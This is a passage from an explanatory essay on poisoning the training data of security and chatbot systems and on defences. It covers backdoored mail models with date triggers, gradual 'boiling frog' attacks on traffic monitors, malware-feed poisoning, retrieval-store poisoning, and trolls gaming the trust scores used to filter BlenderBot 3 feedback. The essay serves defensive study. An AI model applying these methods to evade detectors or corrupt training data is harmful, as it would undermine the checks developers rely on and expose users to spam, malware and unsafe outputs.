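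If the developer compares each candidate filter only with the previous version, an attacker can change the filter gradually without being noticed. For example, if the developer investigates changes above 1% and the attacker shifts the verdicts by 0.5% at each retraining, ten retrainings can move the filter by 5% without an alarm. Comparing the candidate with a much older version as well would reveal the drift, but the difference would also include a year or so of legitimate change.

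The third countermeasure is the golden set, which Bursztein would fill with both attacks and normal content, representative of what the system handles. Requiring a filter to get every example right before launch is stricter than requiring a good average. If 20 messages in a golden set of 10,000 come from one spam campaign, a filter that gets all 20 wrong loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, and a developer who looks at the average might let that pass. The strict rule will sometimes block a better filter over a single odd message, so the developer also needs a way to decide whether an example still belongs in the set. Bursztein does not say how large Gmail's golden set is or how many launches it stopped.

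### DeepQuarantine

The security company Kaspersky attacked one of its own mail models to see whether measures like these would work, and described the results in *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* on its research site, Securelist. The model, DeepQuarantine, is a neural network that reads only technical headers, such as the name of the mail program and the message's identification code. It holds suspicious messages while analysts write new filter rules, and the system then rescans the messages. It has to be accurate because every mistake delays legitimate mail.

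DeepQuarantine learns from the verdicts of Kaspersky's anti-spam engine on the mail of consenting customers, not from clicks. An attacker can still control these training labels. To delay a rival company's mail, the attacker sends spam with headers like the rival's and an obvious phishing link in the body. The engine correctly labels the message as spam, and DeepQuarantine, which never reads the body, learns to associate the rival's headers with spam. Limits on user reports would not affect this attack.

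Kaspersky added such messages to the training data in shares from 0.1% to 10%, and added the same share to the test data, since both came from the same stream of verdicts. Precision (the share of spam verdicts that were correct) and recall (the share of spam that the model caught) hardly changed, because the poisoned test messages were also labeled "spam" and a model that had learned to call them spam was scored as correct. Holdout replay needs examples that an attacker could not have supplied, so a random sample of field data is not enough.

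Once poisoned messages made up more than 5% of the training data, the model strongly tended to quarantine the rival's real mail. With 100 million training messages, the attacker would have to send more than five million, and Kaspersky thought its monitoring would probably detect this. The researchers then added a trigger, the date on which the new model was due for release. They put it in the poisoned messages' identification codes, where some mail programs write the time. With the trigger, 0.1% was enough, or 100,000 messages out of 100 million. Precision and recall again stayed the same.

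An attacker is unlikely to know the release date, so in a third experiment they set the date a year ahead. The poisoning left no trace in the tests. Kaspersky concluded that even a dark launch or an A/B test would not help, because no mail with the trigger date would arrive during either one. (By "dark launch" it means releasing the update to a small pilot group of clients, which is closer to Bursztein's A/B test.)

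Kaspersky also had doubts about the other two countermeasures. An attacker can spread messages across a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, so that the developer cannot group them by internet address. A golden set goes out of date as mail changes. The company preferred to compare the old and new models, but had trouble finding a suitable statistical test. With a lot of data, standard tests showed significant differences even between two models trained on clean data. With less data, they often showed none, because the sample might contain no mail from the targeted company.

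Kaspersky chose the Wasserstein distance between the two models' scores for legitimate mail. If each set of scores is pictured as a pile of sand along a line from 0 to 1, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it moves. To find the normal range of distances, the researchers repeatedly sampled the predictions of clean models trained in different periods. They treated a distance well outside that range as a sign of poisoning. The test detected the first two attacks and missed the delayed one. Kaspersky does not report the test's false alarm rate or the smallest attack it can detect.

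A small attack can be hard to detect from the distance alone. Suppose the rival sends 1,000 of a million legitimate messages, and poisoning raises their scores from 0.05 to 0.95 while the other scores stay the same. The distance is 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.0009. If clean retrainings normally differ by 0.002, the attack would not stand out from normal variation. Comparing scores sender by sender would reveal it, because the rival's average score would have risen by 0.9, but the developer would also have to investigate many harmless jumps among small senders.

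To counter delayed attacks, Kaspersky recommends auditing the training data for backdoors and testing the model's resistance to them. For example, a developer could move the dates in a set of trusted messages forward a day at a time and score the messages again after each change. This would expose the attack in the third experiment, but the developer would first have to suspect that the trigger was a date.

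## Network traffic and malware feeds: filtering out anomalies

Kaspersky's mail model learned from the verdicts of a separate engine, but other security systems learn what is normal from the data that passes through them. A network monitor, for example, builds a model of ordinary traffic and raises an alarm when new traffic departs from it. Because traffic patterns change, the operator retrains the monitor regularly, often every week, and leaves out any traffic that set off an alarm. The monitor therefore filters its own training data, so an attacker who weakens it one week can more easily get malicious traffic into the training set the next.

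### What a backbone monitor treats as normal

A group at Berkeley and Intel, again including Nelson, attacked a monitor designed for an internet provider's backbone. They used 2004 traffic from Abilene, the Internet2 network's backbone, which had 12 access points. The data gave the traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week.

Each measurement is thus a list of 54 numbers. Many of them rise and fall together, because one stream of traffic crosses several links and most streams follow the same daily rhythm. The monitor uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which such lists vary most. On Abilene, four directions captured most of the variation. The monitor splits each new measurement y into the part that these directions explain, y_n, and a remainder, y_a:

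y = y_n + y_a, with an alarm if ‖y_a‖² > Q

The operator sets the threshold Q so that only a small share of normal measurements should exceed it. A denial-of-service attack, which floods one victim with traffic, adds volume to a few links without a matching change on the others. Most of that volume ends up in the remainder and triggers the alarm.

PCA measures variation as variance, the average squared distance from the mean, so a few extreme values have a large effect. If the traffic on one route swings widely during the training week, PCA will treat wide swings on that route as normal. An attacker who controls one access point can cause these swings by adding junk traffic to the route they intend to flood later.

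The monitor missed 4% of simulated floods without poisoning. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports that adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the links along the route doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. Rubinstein's doctoral thesis, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, puts the increase at sevenfold for the same 10%. A follow-up paper, *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), tested an attacker who could see every link and future traffic. Adding 10% more traffic then produced a miss rate of 38%. No real attacker knows that much, and the group included this case to find the limits of the method.

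### The boiling frog

All these attacks took place within one training week. A more patient attacker can add a little junk traffic in the first week and more each week after that. The group called this the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that stays in slowly heated water. With traffic rising by 5% a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of getting a flood past the monitor.

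The operator in this scenario retrains from scratch each week and removes every measurement that the current monitor flags, but neither step helps much. The first week's junk traffic is too small to trigger alarms, so it stays in the training data, and the new monitor allows slightly wider swings on that route. The second week's larger amount of junk traffic then passes the filter. Retraining from scratch discards the old monitor's parameters, but the new monitor is still trained on data that the old one filtered.

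As with gradual shifts in a mail filter, comparing current traffic with traffic from a month earlier would show the increase, which is about 16% if the weekly rises compound, but it would also show every legitimate change in the network.

The group ran the test on artificial data because their six months of real Abilene traffic changed so much between weeks that the PCA monitor did not work consistently even without an attack. They generated several weeks of steady traffic modelled on one real week. They argue that this makes their result stronger, since steady traffic is the easiest case for the monitor. That seems right about the attack, but an operator whose monitor was already unreliable on real traffic would have had other reasons not to depend on it.

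### Replacing the variance with a median

The group's defence, which they named ANTIDOTE, leaves the weekly retraining in place and changes what the monitor computes. In place of the variance it uses the median absolute deviation:

MAD = 1.486 × median of |rᵢ − median of all r|

The factor 1.486 makes the result match the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.

Suppose a route has ten readings in the training week: 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 103 and 105. The standard deviation is 2.9 and the scaled median absolute deviation (MAD) is 3.0. An attacker adds 30 to each of the two largest readings, which raises total traffic by 6%. The standard deviation rises to 14.9, while the MAD stays at 3.0. A later reading of 120 would have been nearly seven standard deviations from the mean before the attack, but is less than one afterwards. It is 6.7 MADs from the median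 in both cases.

Finding the directions with the greatest MAD is harder than finding those with the greatest variance, so the group used an approximate search called PCA-GRID. They also replaced the formula for the threshold Q. The standard formula assumes that the remainders follow a normal distribution, but on Abilene they had longer tails. The new formula fits a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails than the normal, and estimates its centre and spread from the median and the MAD. The standard formula would still have let the attacker push up the threshold, and it badly underestimated the spread of the remainders that PCA-GRID produced.

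On unpoisoned data, ANTIDOTE missed floods and raised false alarms at almost the same rates as ordinary PCA. Rubinstein and colleagues report that under poisoning it performed far better than PCA and rejected more of the contaminated training data. It is less demanding than most of the defences covered so far, because it discards little honest data and needs no information about who sent what.

The median protects the monitor only if the attacker affects a minority of readings. If an attacker raised six of ten readings from about 100 to about 130, the median would move to about 130, and the monitor would treat that level as normal. An attacker who adds junk traffic around the clock is easier to notice by other means, but the median alone would not reveal the attack.

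Other kinds of monitor may be harder to poison. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that neural-network detectors that keep learning while they guard industrial control systems were fairly robust to poisoning.

### How far a limited share of traffic can move a detector

These experiments tested particular attacks, and a cleverer attacker might have done better. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proves how much any attacker could achieve against a simpler detector.

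The detector keeps the mean of n data points, which serves as its centre c, and raises an alarm when a new point lies further than a radius r from it. In the version that is easiest to analyse, each accepted point x moves the centre a little:

new c = c + (x − c)/n

An accepted point lies at most r from the centre, so it can move the centre by at most r/n. Kloft and Laskov define D as the distance the centre has moved towards the attacker's goal, divided by r. An attacker who sends all the traffic reaches D = i/n after i points. With n = 1,000, moving the centre by one radius takes 1,000 points.

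An earlier analysis by Nelson and Joseph seemed more favourable to the defender because it assumed a detector that never discards a point, so each new one counts for less. If the attacker adds i points to n initial ones, the centre moves by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. With 1,000 initial points, the attacker needs 1,718 more to move the centre by one radius and about 19,000 to move it by three. But a detector that never discards points cannot adapt to changes in traffic. The gain is also small over short distances. Moving the centre by 0.18 radii, which was enough for every attack that Kloft and Laskov tried, takes 197 points instead of 180.

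An anomaly detector was tested on 2,950 real web requests recorded at a German research institute, Fraunhofer FIRST, and on 20 kinds of exploit, meaning requests that take advantage of flaws in web software. The detector made room for each new training point by dropping the most similar old one. An attacker with full control of the traffic had to replace at most 35% of the 250-point training set to make the detector accept any one of the exploits. The replacement rule cut the attacker's rate of progress by about half on this data, but in simulations with many dimensions it slowed the attacker less than the simple averaging rule did.

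Real attackers rarely send all the traffic. Suppose they send a share ν and honest users send the rest. Honest requests scatter around the original centre, so each one pulls the shifted centre back by D/n on average, while each of the attacker's pushes it forward by at most 1/n. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)D. The expected shift after i requests is

E(D) = (1 − k) × ν/(1 − ν), where k = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i

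As i grows, k shrinks to zero and the shift approaches ν/(1 − ν), the number of requests the attacker sends for each honest one. Continuing the attack for longer does not raise this limit.

| Attacker's share of traffic | Furthest expected shift, in radii | Exploits within reach, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 5 |
| 15% | 0.176 | 18 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 20 |

The last column compares the limit with each exploit's distance from the detector's boundary, which ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii. The attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov used a simulation to check the hardest case, an exploit against Microsoft's web server for which the formula predicted 15.2%. The attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

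In this analysis, every poisoned point gets past the filter, but the damage still has an upper limit. When a detector averages its data, the share of the data that is poisoned determines the outcome, which was not the case for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. Adding honest traffic or limiting how much one party can send directly reduces the damage an attacker can do.

The protection is much weaker for small sites. On a site with ten million honest requests a day, the hardest exploit needs about 1.8 million poisoned ones a day, which Kloft and Laskov expect to be prohibitively expensive. On a site with 1,000 honest requests a day, it would need only 180. With n = 1,000 and a 16% attacker share, the formula gives the required shift after about 3,300 requests, or less than three days of that site's traffic. The attacker would send only about 530 of them.

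### Stopping the updates when false alarms rise

The formula above assumes that the detector keeps accepting every honest request, but as the centre moves, some honest requests on the far side fall outside the radius. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back and the attacker can shift it faster.

Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false alarm rate. If it passes a limit α, the operator restores an earlier safe version of the detector and turns off learning for the time being. The furthest expected shift is then

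(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For a 5% share and α = 0.5%, this comes to 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 when honest requests are always accepted. The researchers set α at 0.5% to avoid disturbing the operator unnecessarily, because small attacks on a detector with a normal false alarm rate of 0.1% did not push the rate above 0.5%.

An operator would have to know which alarms are false. The researchers knew this in their experiment because they tested the detector on 500 requests known to be harmless. On live traffic, some alarms come from real attacks, so an outsider could freeze the detector's learning at any time by sending a burst of obvious exploits to raise the alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing the incoming data for, say, 24 hours and estimating the false-alarm rate from the whole batch before the detector learns from any of it. That gives a steadier estimate, but a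 person or a second system would still have to separate false alarms from true ones.

The proof also assumes that honest traffic keeps the same average throughout the attack, but the detector needs retraining because that average changes. When it does, the ceiling applies only to the part of the movement that the attacker causes, and the operator sees only the total.

### A malware feed with a three-model filter

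The detectors above learn from unlabelled traffic. Antivirus companies have a harder problem because their models learn from files that must first be labelled malicious or harmless. One estimate puts the number of new malware samples at 560,000 a day, far too many for analysts to read, so the companies largely automate collection, labelling and retraining.

Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, built a small version of such a system at the Czech Technical University in Prague. They gathered Windows programs from ordinary installations and public malware collections and removed near-duplicates. For the experiments they used 12,500 files, half harmless and half malicious, and split their data four ways:

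- 40% to train the defender's first model
- 20% as the incoming feed of new files
- 20% to train the filter that checks the feed
- 20% as a holdout set for the final tests

The filter consists of three models trained with the same learning method on different features of a file. The first uses how often each byte value occurs, the second uses the text and library names inside the file, and the third uses the file's structure. A file enters the training set only if all three models give it the same label. Otherwise, it can go to an analyst.

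The attacker adds harmless-looking material to working malware until the file resembles ordinary software, but the malware still works. Because the attacker cannot see the defender's model, they test the files on a stand-in trained on public data. If the files enter the feed labeled "harmless", the next model learns to let similar malware through.

The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files and kept 84.5% of the clean data. These are good results, but they apply more narrowly than they seem to.

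### What the 95.6% measures

The researchers retrained the defender's model on several versions of the poisoned feed, with every poisoned file admitted and labelled harmless. Recall is the share of malware that the model detects, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless files that it flags.

| Average growth of each altered file | Poison share | Recall | False alarm rate | Alarm threshold |
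|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.597 |
| 75 KB | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.794 |
| 312 KB | 5.24% | 93.5% | 2.1% | 0.678 |
| 392 KB | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 0.674 |
| 632 KB | 6.68% | 93.0% | 1.9% | 0.701 |
| 758 KB | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.700 |

The 95.6% catch rate is for the attack in the last row, which lowered recall by only 1.6 percentage points even with no filter. The most harmful attack altered the files least and had the smallest poison share, but the paper's table of catch rates does not cover it. The text describes these lightly altered files as highly detectable by the structural model but gives no number, while the conclusion presents the heavier alterations as the ones a filter catches easily. A developer therefore cannot tell how much of the most harmful attack would get through.

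The drop in recall to 86.0% is also hard to interpret because the alarm threshold, the score the defender sets as the cutoff for malware, changed at the same time. In the lightest attack it rose from 0.597 to 0.794, which makes the model miss more malware but raise fewer false alarms. If the holdout set is a fifth of the 12,500 files, with about 1,250 of each kind, the poisoned model missed about 175 malicious files instead of 66 and wrongly flagged about 12 harmless ones instead of 40. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the threshold, barely changed, from 0.9922 to 0.9918. So the retrained model still ranked files almost as well as before, and with a lower threshold it would probably have caught most of the additional malware it missed.

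The mislabeled malware may have done its damage mainly by raising the threshold, which Dolejš and colleagues chose to keep false alarms low. Malware labeled "harmless" looks like a false alarm whenever the model scores it correctly, and a defender who sees many such cases will raise the threshold to get rid of them. This is a guess, but it fits the figures. It would also be the same kind of error that Kaspersky found when poisoned messages entered its test data. A defender could avoid it by setting the threshold on files that never came through the feed.

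The light attack may have done more harm than the heavy one because its files still looked like ordinary malware. The stand-in classed 32.6% of the lightly altered files as harmless, but the alteration had changed its verdict from "malicious" to "harmless" on only 2.9% of the attacker's malware, so it had already misjudged most of those files before they were altered. If those were the files that went into the feed, as the poison shares suggest, the attack came close to simply mislabeling difficult malware. Training on such files gives a model contradictory examples of real malware, whereas from the heavily altered files it may learn only that files with a lot of added material are harmless. The researchers attribute the difference to small changes keeping the files closer to the model's decision boundary.

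### Labels, lost data and later rounds

When the poisoned files kept their correct "malicious" label, the retrained model performed about as well as before. The damage in this attack therefore came from the wrong labels, and labelling each file reliably would be enough to stop it. Reliable labels would not have stopped the attacks on SpamBayes and Kaspersky's mail model, which succeeded with correctly labelled spam. An attacker who wants harmless software blocked could try the same with correctly labelled malware, which this study did not test.

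Most of the filter's catch rate came from its structural model, which alone caught 94.2% of the heavily altered files. The byte model alone caught 25.0% and the text model 18.4%. Requiring all three to agree added 1.4 percentage points. On the holdout set, the structural model wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless files, the text model 7.6% and the byte model 17.6%. The full filter lost 15.5% of clean data, but this figure also covers malicious files, so the comparison is rough. Still, the two weaker models seem to have removed a good deal of clean data for a small gain. They might be more useful against an attacker who had learned to deceive the structural model.

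If a company lost 15.5% of 560,000 files a day, it would have to discard about 87,000 or send them to analysts. The models would have disagreed on these files, and some would probably be new kinds of malware, which are the main reason to retrain. The Berkeley group had the same worry about RONI and new kinds of spam. The paper does not report which clean files the filter rejected, or how well a model performs after training on the files it accepted. It reports the catch rate and clean-data loss for one attack, and the damage only for attacks run without a filter.

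The attacker in the study also did not try to find out how the filter worked, and had only one chance to poison the data. Dolejš and colleagues list repeated poisoning and larger datasets as future work. Repeated poisoning could matter a great deal if the company also retrains the filter on files that the filter has admitted. The 4.4% of heavily altered files that got through would then influence what it accepts next time, as in the Boiling Frog attack.

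Filters that judge items as they arrive can also fail when each item is harmless on its own. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) found an extreme case in retrieval stores, the document collections that a chatbot searches for answers without being retrained. The best detector that checked documents on admission caught 4.2% of coordinated attacks at a 1% false positive rate, because the planted documents looked like a legitimate upload on a niche subject. A detector that could also see users' questions caught all the attacks at the same false positive rate.

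## BlenderBot 3: weighting data by how far its contributor is trusted

Anomaly filters check the content of each item. A developer who knows which items came from the same person can also assess how far to trust that person. Meta tried this on data for a public chatbot.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay had already given developers a warning about hostile users. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and it was meant to talk like a 19-year-old American. It was soon posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down after about 16 hours. Fortune (2016) attributed the offensive tweets to what Tay had learned, and people still often cite Tay as a model that its users poisoned.

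The public record doesn't settle whether users poisoned Tay or only misused it, and the evidence for poisoning is thin. According to a press report collected in the AI Incident Database, many of the worst tweets were copies, because Tay would post whatever a user told it to "repeat after me", which requires no learning. Tay also wrote some offensive tweets without being told what to say. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. But a model could produce that reply from its original training data, with no change to its parameters. Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote that the company had made a "critical oversight" but did not say what it was.

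### Retraining in batches

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022 and planned to retrain it on the conversations people had there. Adults in the United States could use it after agreeing that Meta might release their chats for research, and they could untick a box to exclude a conversation. They could also give any of the bot's messages a thumbs up or a thumbs down, with a reason such as "off topic" or "rude".

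Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) call this continual learning in *BlenderBot 3*, but explain that training happens in successive large batches, never during a conversation. That leaves time to filter the data first.

They also checked how reliable the ratings were by asking three paid crowdworkers to rate the same messages. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the visitors' likes and 79% of their dislikes. The team counted a message as disliked if any of the three disliked it, which makes likes look less reliable than they were. Even so, honest people evidently disagree a good deal about what makes a good reply, so a developer looking for saboteurs has to tell them apart from honest people who disagree.

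### The SafetyMix benchmark

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SafetyMix, a benchmark for comparing ways of filtering such data. The task is to train a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from users who may be lying.

The team started with 30,000 messages that crowdworkers had written for an earlier project, 10% of them unsafe. Half were ordinary and half were deliberately difficult, such as insults without swear words. The team assigned about ten messages to each simulated user and changed the labels to match the user's type. Helpers label everything correctly. Basic trolls give the wrong label 80% of the time, while other types of troll label everything "safe", label everything "unsafe", or often pick a label at random.

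In the main experiments, half the users were trolls. Each training set had only 200 messages, from about 20 users, with 24 more for validation, because with more data the task would have been too easy. The test set was 1,000 clean messages, 100 of them unsafe. The team gave the two classes equal weight in scoring, so a classifier that labels everything safe has an error rate of 50%.

### Judging the message and judging the person

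Per-example removal looks at each message separately and uses the suspect data to check itself:

1. Split the training messages into several parts.
2. Train a model on all the parts but one, and predict the labels in the part left out.
3. Do this for every part, and remove each message whose predicted label differs from the user's.
4. Train a model on what remains and filter the validation messages with it in the same way.
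5. Train the final classifier on the filtered data.

Per-user removal makes the same predictions but counts the mismatches for each user. If a user's share of mismatches exceeds a threshold, the developer discards everything that user sent. If a troll labels a fifth of messages correctly, this discards those correct labels too. The combined method discards all data from the worst users, then applies per-example removal to everyone else.

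The soft score blends the two kinds of evidence for each message x:

score(x) = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × (average f of the same user's other messages)

Here f(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the label the user chose. If the model assigns a message a 0.45 probability of being unsafe and the user marked it safe, f(x) is 0.55. The developer removes messages that score below a threshold, and tunes both the threshold and α.

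Suppose α and the threshold are both 0.5, and the model usually gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct label. A helper's messages then average 0.9. A troll who lies 80% of the time averages 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.26.

| Message | f | Average of the user's other messages | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful label from a troll | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.41 | Removed |
| The same label from a helper | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.73 | Kept |
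| Correct label from a troll | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.58 | Kept |

Per-example removal would have treated the two doubtful labels alike, and per-user removal would have thrown out the troll's correct one.

The published descriptions of this score don't quite match. The printed formula ignores the user's record when α is 1, but Ju and colleagues write that this happens when α is 0. Shuster and colleagues describe a version that adds α times the sum of the user's other scores, and that version does ignore the record when α is 0. For anyone copying the method, the average is safer than the sum. Scores are never negative, so extra messages can raise a sum but never lower it, and an account that posts enough could pass a fixed threshold through volume alone.

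### What the filters gained and lost

For each type of troll, the table gives the final classifier's error rate when half the users were trolls of that type. Perfect removal uses the benchmark's answer key to take out exactly the right messages, so it shows the best any filter could do.

| Trolls' behaviour | No defence | Per-example | Per-user | Combined | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
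| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Flip 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Flip 80%, difficult messages only | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Label everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Label 80% at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Send only unsafe messages, labelled safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

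Against trolls who flip labels, the combined method cut the error from 31% to 12%, and perfect removal would have cut it to 8%. When nobody was attacking, the method seemed to do little harm, with an error of 5% instead of 4%. That difference is about two more missed insults among the 100 in the test set, and the published table gives only averages over five or ten runs, so it could be chance. Per-user removal alone did worse than per-example removal against this attack, which suggests that the gain comes from using both.

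Against label-flipping trolls, the combined method removed 83% of the bad data (its recall), but nearly half of what it removed was good (54% precision). A filter this simple is therefore acceptable only if its mistakes do little harm.

If 80 of the 200 labels were false, the filter removed about 66 of them along with 57 of the 120 correct ones, or 47%. It left about 77 messages, 14 of them with false labels, so false labels fell from 40% of the data to 18%. The soft score caught more of the false labels, with a recall of 95%, but under the same assumption it also removed 70 correct ones and left only 54 messages. Its error was 15%, probably because so little data was left to learn from. Losing half the messages would matter far less to a service with millions of them than to a benchmark with 200, provided that the lost half is not all of one kind.

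Ju and colleagues also tried soft bootstrapping, which removes no data. It trains the classifier towards a mixture of the user's label and the classifier's own current prediction, so a label that looks wrong has less effect. This did not increase the error when there were no trolls, but it only cut the error to 24% when trolls flipped labels.

### When trolls decide what looks normal

The most worrying results are in the last row of the table, for what the team calls gaslight trolls, who send only difficult unsafe messages and mark them all as safe. With no defence, the error was 21%. All the methods that remove data raised it, to between 28% and 38%, and so did a variant of per-example removal that flips suspicious labels instead of deleting them (29%). Soft bootstrapping left it at 21%.

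This probably happens because the filter learns which labels are correct from the same data it is meant to clean. When trolls flip labels at random across all kinds of messages, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones for each kind, because 60% of the labels are right. But gaslight trolls are the only people in the data who send difficult insults, so every difficult insult the checking model is trained on is labeled "safe", and it learns that such messages are safe.

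Suppose the model now gives an insult only a 0.2 chance of being unsafe. A troll who marks it safe gets an f of 0.8, while an honest user who marks a similar insult unsafe gets 0.2. Among honest users, those who flag abuse are penalized most, since their labels differ most often from what the model has learned. Averaging over the user's other messages makes this worse, because it spreads the error to everything those users send.

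The measurements fit this for two of the methods. Per-example removal caught 12% of the bad messages, and only 29% of the messages it removed came from trolls. The soft score caught 7%, and only 22% of the messages it removed came from trolls.

Per-user removal doesn't fit this pattern. With 100% precision and 63% recall, it discarded many of the trolls' messages and no honest ones, yet it had the highest error, 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest only that the difficulty of the messages and the one-sided labels may both matter. Another possible reason is that the 24 validation messages, which the developer uses to pick thresholds and decide when to stop training, also came from users. Trolls may have skewed them, as poisoned mail skewed Kaspersky's tests. Precision and recall alone are not enough to judge a filter, since this one looked the best of the four on those two measures.

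Splitting the data differently would not help much. Even if no model checked a user whose other messages it was trained on, ten trolls who all behave the same way would still make each other look trustworthy. As with "not spam" reports, the risk depends on the attacker's share of one kind of data rather than of the whole dataset. It is safer to check the data with a model trained on trusted labels, though that model is limited to what it has already learned to recognize.

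### Trying it on real conversations

The team did this when it tested the approach on BlenderBot 3's own users. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of 527 messages from 81 conversations was a good response. The team scored the messages with an existing safety classifier trained on crowdworkers' data, and compared scoring each message alone with using the soft score. Adding the user's record improved the trade-off between precision and recall for various values of α.

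This result is encouraging but narrow. The visitors had not labelled their messages, so the test measured only how well a filter spots bad messages. Nobody retrained a model on the messages that were left. The classifier measures only safety, but the crowdworkers also marked down replies that were nonsensical or off topic. In the larger sample of BlenderBot 3 conversations that these messages came from, 31% of people's messages were poor, and fewer than half of those were rude or inappropriate.

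*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor, BlenderBot 3x, trained on this data. Meta collected 227,637 conversations that users agreed to share between August and November 2022. About 30% of participants were classed as hostile because Meta's safety filter flagged more than 5% of the messages in a conversation, a cut-off the researchers admit is fairly arbitrary. The share of hostile users also depends on publicity, and hostile conversations were much less common during a small advertising trial before the launch, when the press had not yet written about the bot. A developer who measures hostility in a quiet month may therefore set filters that don't suit the users who arrive after press coverage.

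When the team added all the visitors' messages to the training data of a small version of the bot, the share of its replies that an automatic judge rated good fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. So the team used the visitors' ratings to build a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people would call a reply good, and had it label every reply in the data.

A reward model trained on the visitors' raw ratings was right 80.7% of the time. Dropping the ratings of users who disagreed with the model's predictions too often raised this to 82.0%. Training on crowdworkers' ratings instead gave 88.8%, though there were only 22,928 of those against 94,428 from visitors. Combining both gave 89.2%. The test messages were ones on which three paid raters all agreed, which probably favours the paid ratings somewhat. Even so, the smaller set of trusted ratings improved accuracy about six times as much as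 filtering by user did.

For the full 175-billion-parameter model, the team also discarded positively rated examples from any user who had written unsafe messages. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new model's replies good after its third round of training, against 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Xu and colleagues did not train a version without the user filter, so it is unknown how much the filter contributed to the gain. The paid labels, the reward model and a method that trains the bot away from bad replies may account for nearly all of it.

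The same data give a reason to doubt the rule, because rude visitors were often good raters. Crowdworkers agreed with 81% of likes in hostile conversations, compared with 92% in ordinary ones. But when visitors complained that a reply was off topic, crowdworkers agreed with 64% of the complaints in hostile conversations and 61% in ordinary ones. A developer should therefore keep separate records of how a person writes and how they rate.

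Ju and colleagues leave open whether errors would correct themselves over repeated retraining or compound, as they did in the Boiling Frog attack.

### Newcomers

Every SafetyMix user had about ten messages, behaved the same way throughout and kept one identity, but real attackers don't have to do any of these things.

A trust score needs a history. Suppose the checking model is right 80% of the time, and the developer drops every user whose labels differ from its predictions on more than half of their messages. If its errors are independent, the results depend heavily on how much each user has sent:

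| Messages per user | Honest users dropped | Label-flipping trolls dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 68% |
| 3 | 10% | 76% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 81% |

The rule drops a fifth of honest users when each sends one message, but very few when each sends ten. BlenderBot 3's visitors were closer to the one-message end of the table, since the conversations that contained any ratings had only two or three on average.

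Under the soft score, a user's first message has no others to average with, so the developer has to choose a starting value. With the settings from the earlier example and a neutral start of 0.5, a new user's message passes whenever f is at least 0.5. This is the same as per-example removal, so an attacker who opens a new account for each message removes the benefit of judging people. In SafetyMix, that benefit was a drop in error from 19% to 12%. A lower starting value prevents this but shuts out honest newcomers, a drawback the influence limiter shares.

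### Stolen accounts and patient attackers

An attacker who takes over an account with a good record also gets the trust that account has earned. In the earlier example, a plainly false label, to which the model gives only a 0.15 chance of being right, scores 0.33 if it comes from a new account, and the filter removes it. If it comes from an account whose other messages average 0.9, it scores 0.53 and goes into training.

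The account's average falls slowly as the attacker uses it. A false label with an f of 0.15 passes as long as the other messages average at least 0.85. An account with 140 honest messages can therefore send 11 false ones before the filter starts to reject them, and every 14 further honest messages allow one more.

This exchange rate also helps an attacker who has never stolen anything. To place 250 poisoned messages, as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, the attacker would have to send about 3,500 correctly labelled ones, from one account or many. Those are easy to produce, since a program can keep marking obvious insults as unsafe. The developer even benefits from the good labels until the attack begins. If a filter gave credit only for labels that taught the model something, as the influence limiter does, obvious insults would earn almost none. The attacker would then have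 to supply useful data, which is harder to produce.

Averaging only the last 20 messages limits the damage from a sudden takeover, because the stolen account could send only two false labels in a row, instead of 11, before the filter stopped it. But it could send two more after about 20 good ones, so the short window does little to stop a patient attacker. It also makes honest people's scores less stable, because a few unusual messages can outweigh a year of good ones.

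Ramachandran and colleagues found hijacked webmail accounts by looking for groups that voted alike, and the same idea would catch some of these attacks. It works on trolls who copy each other, but works poorly on one person using a few accounts with different histories.

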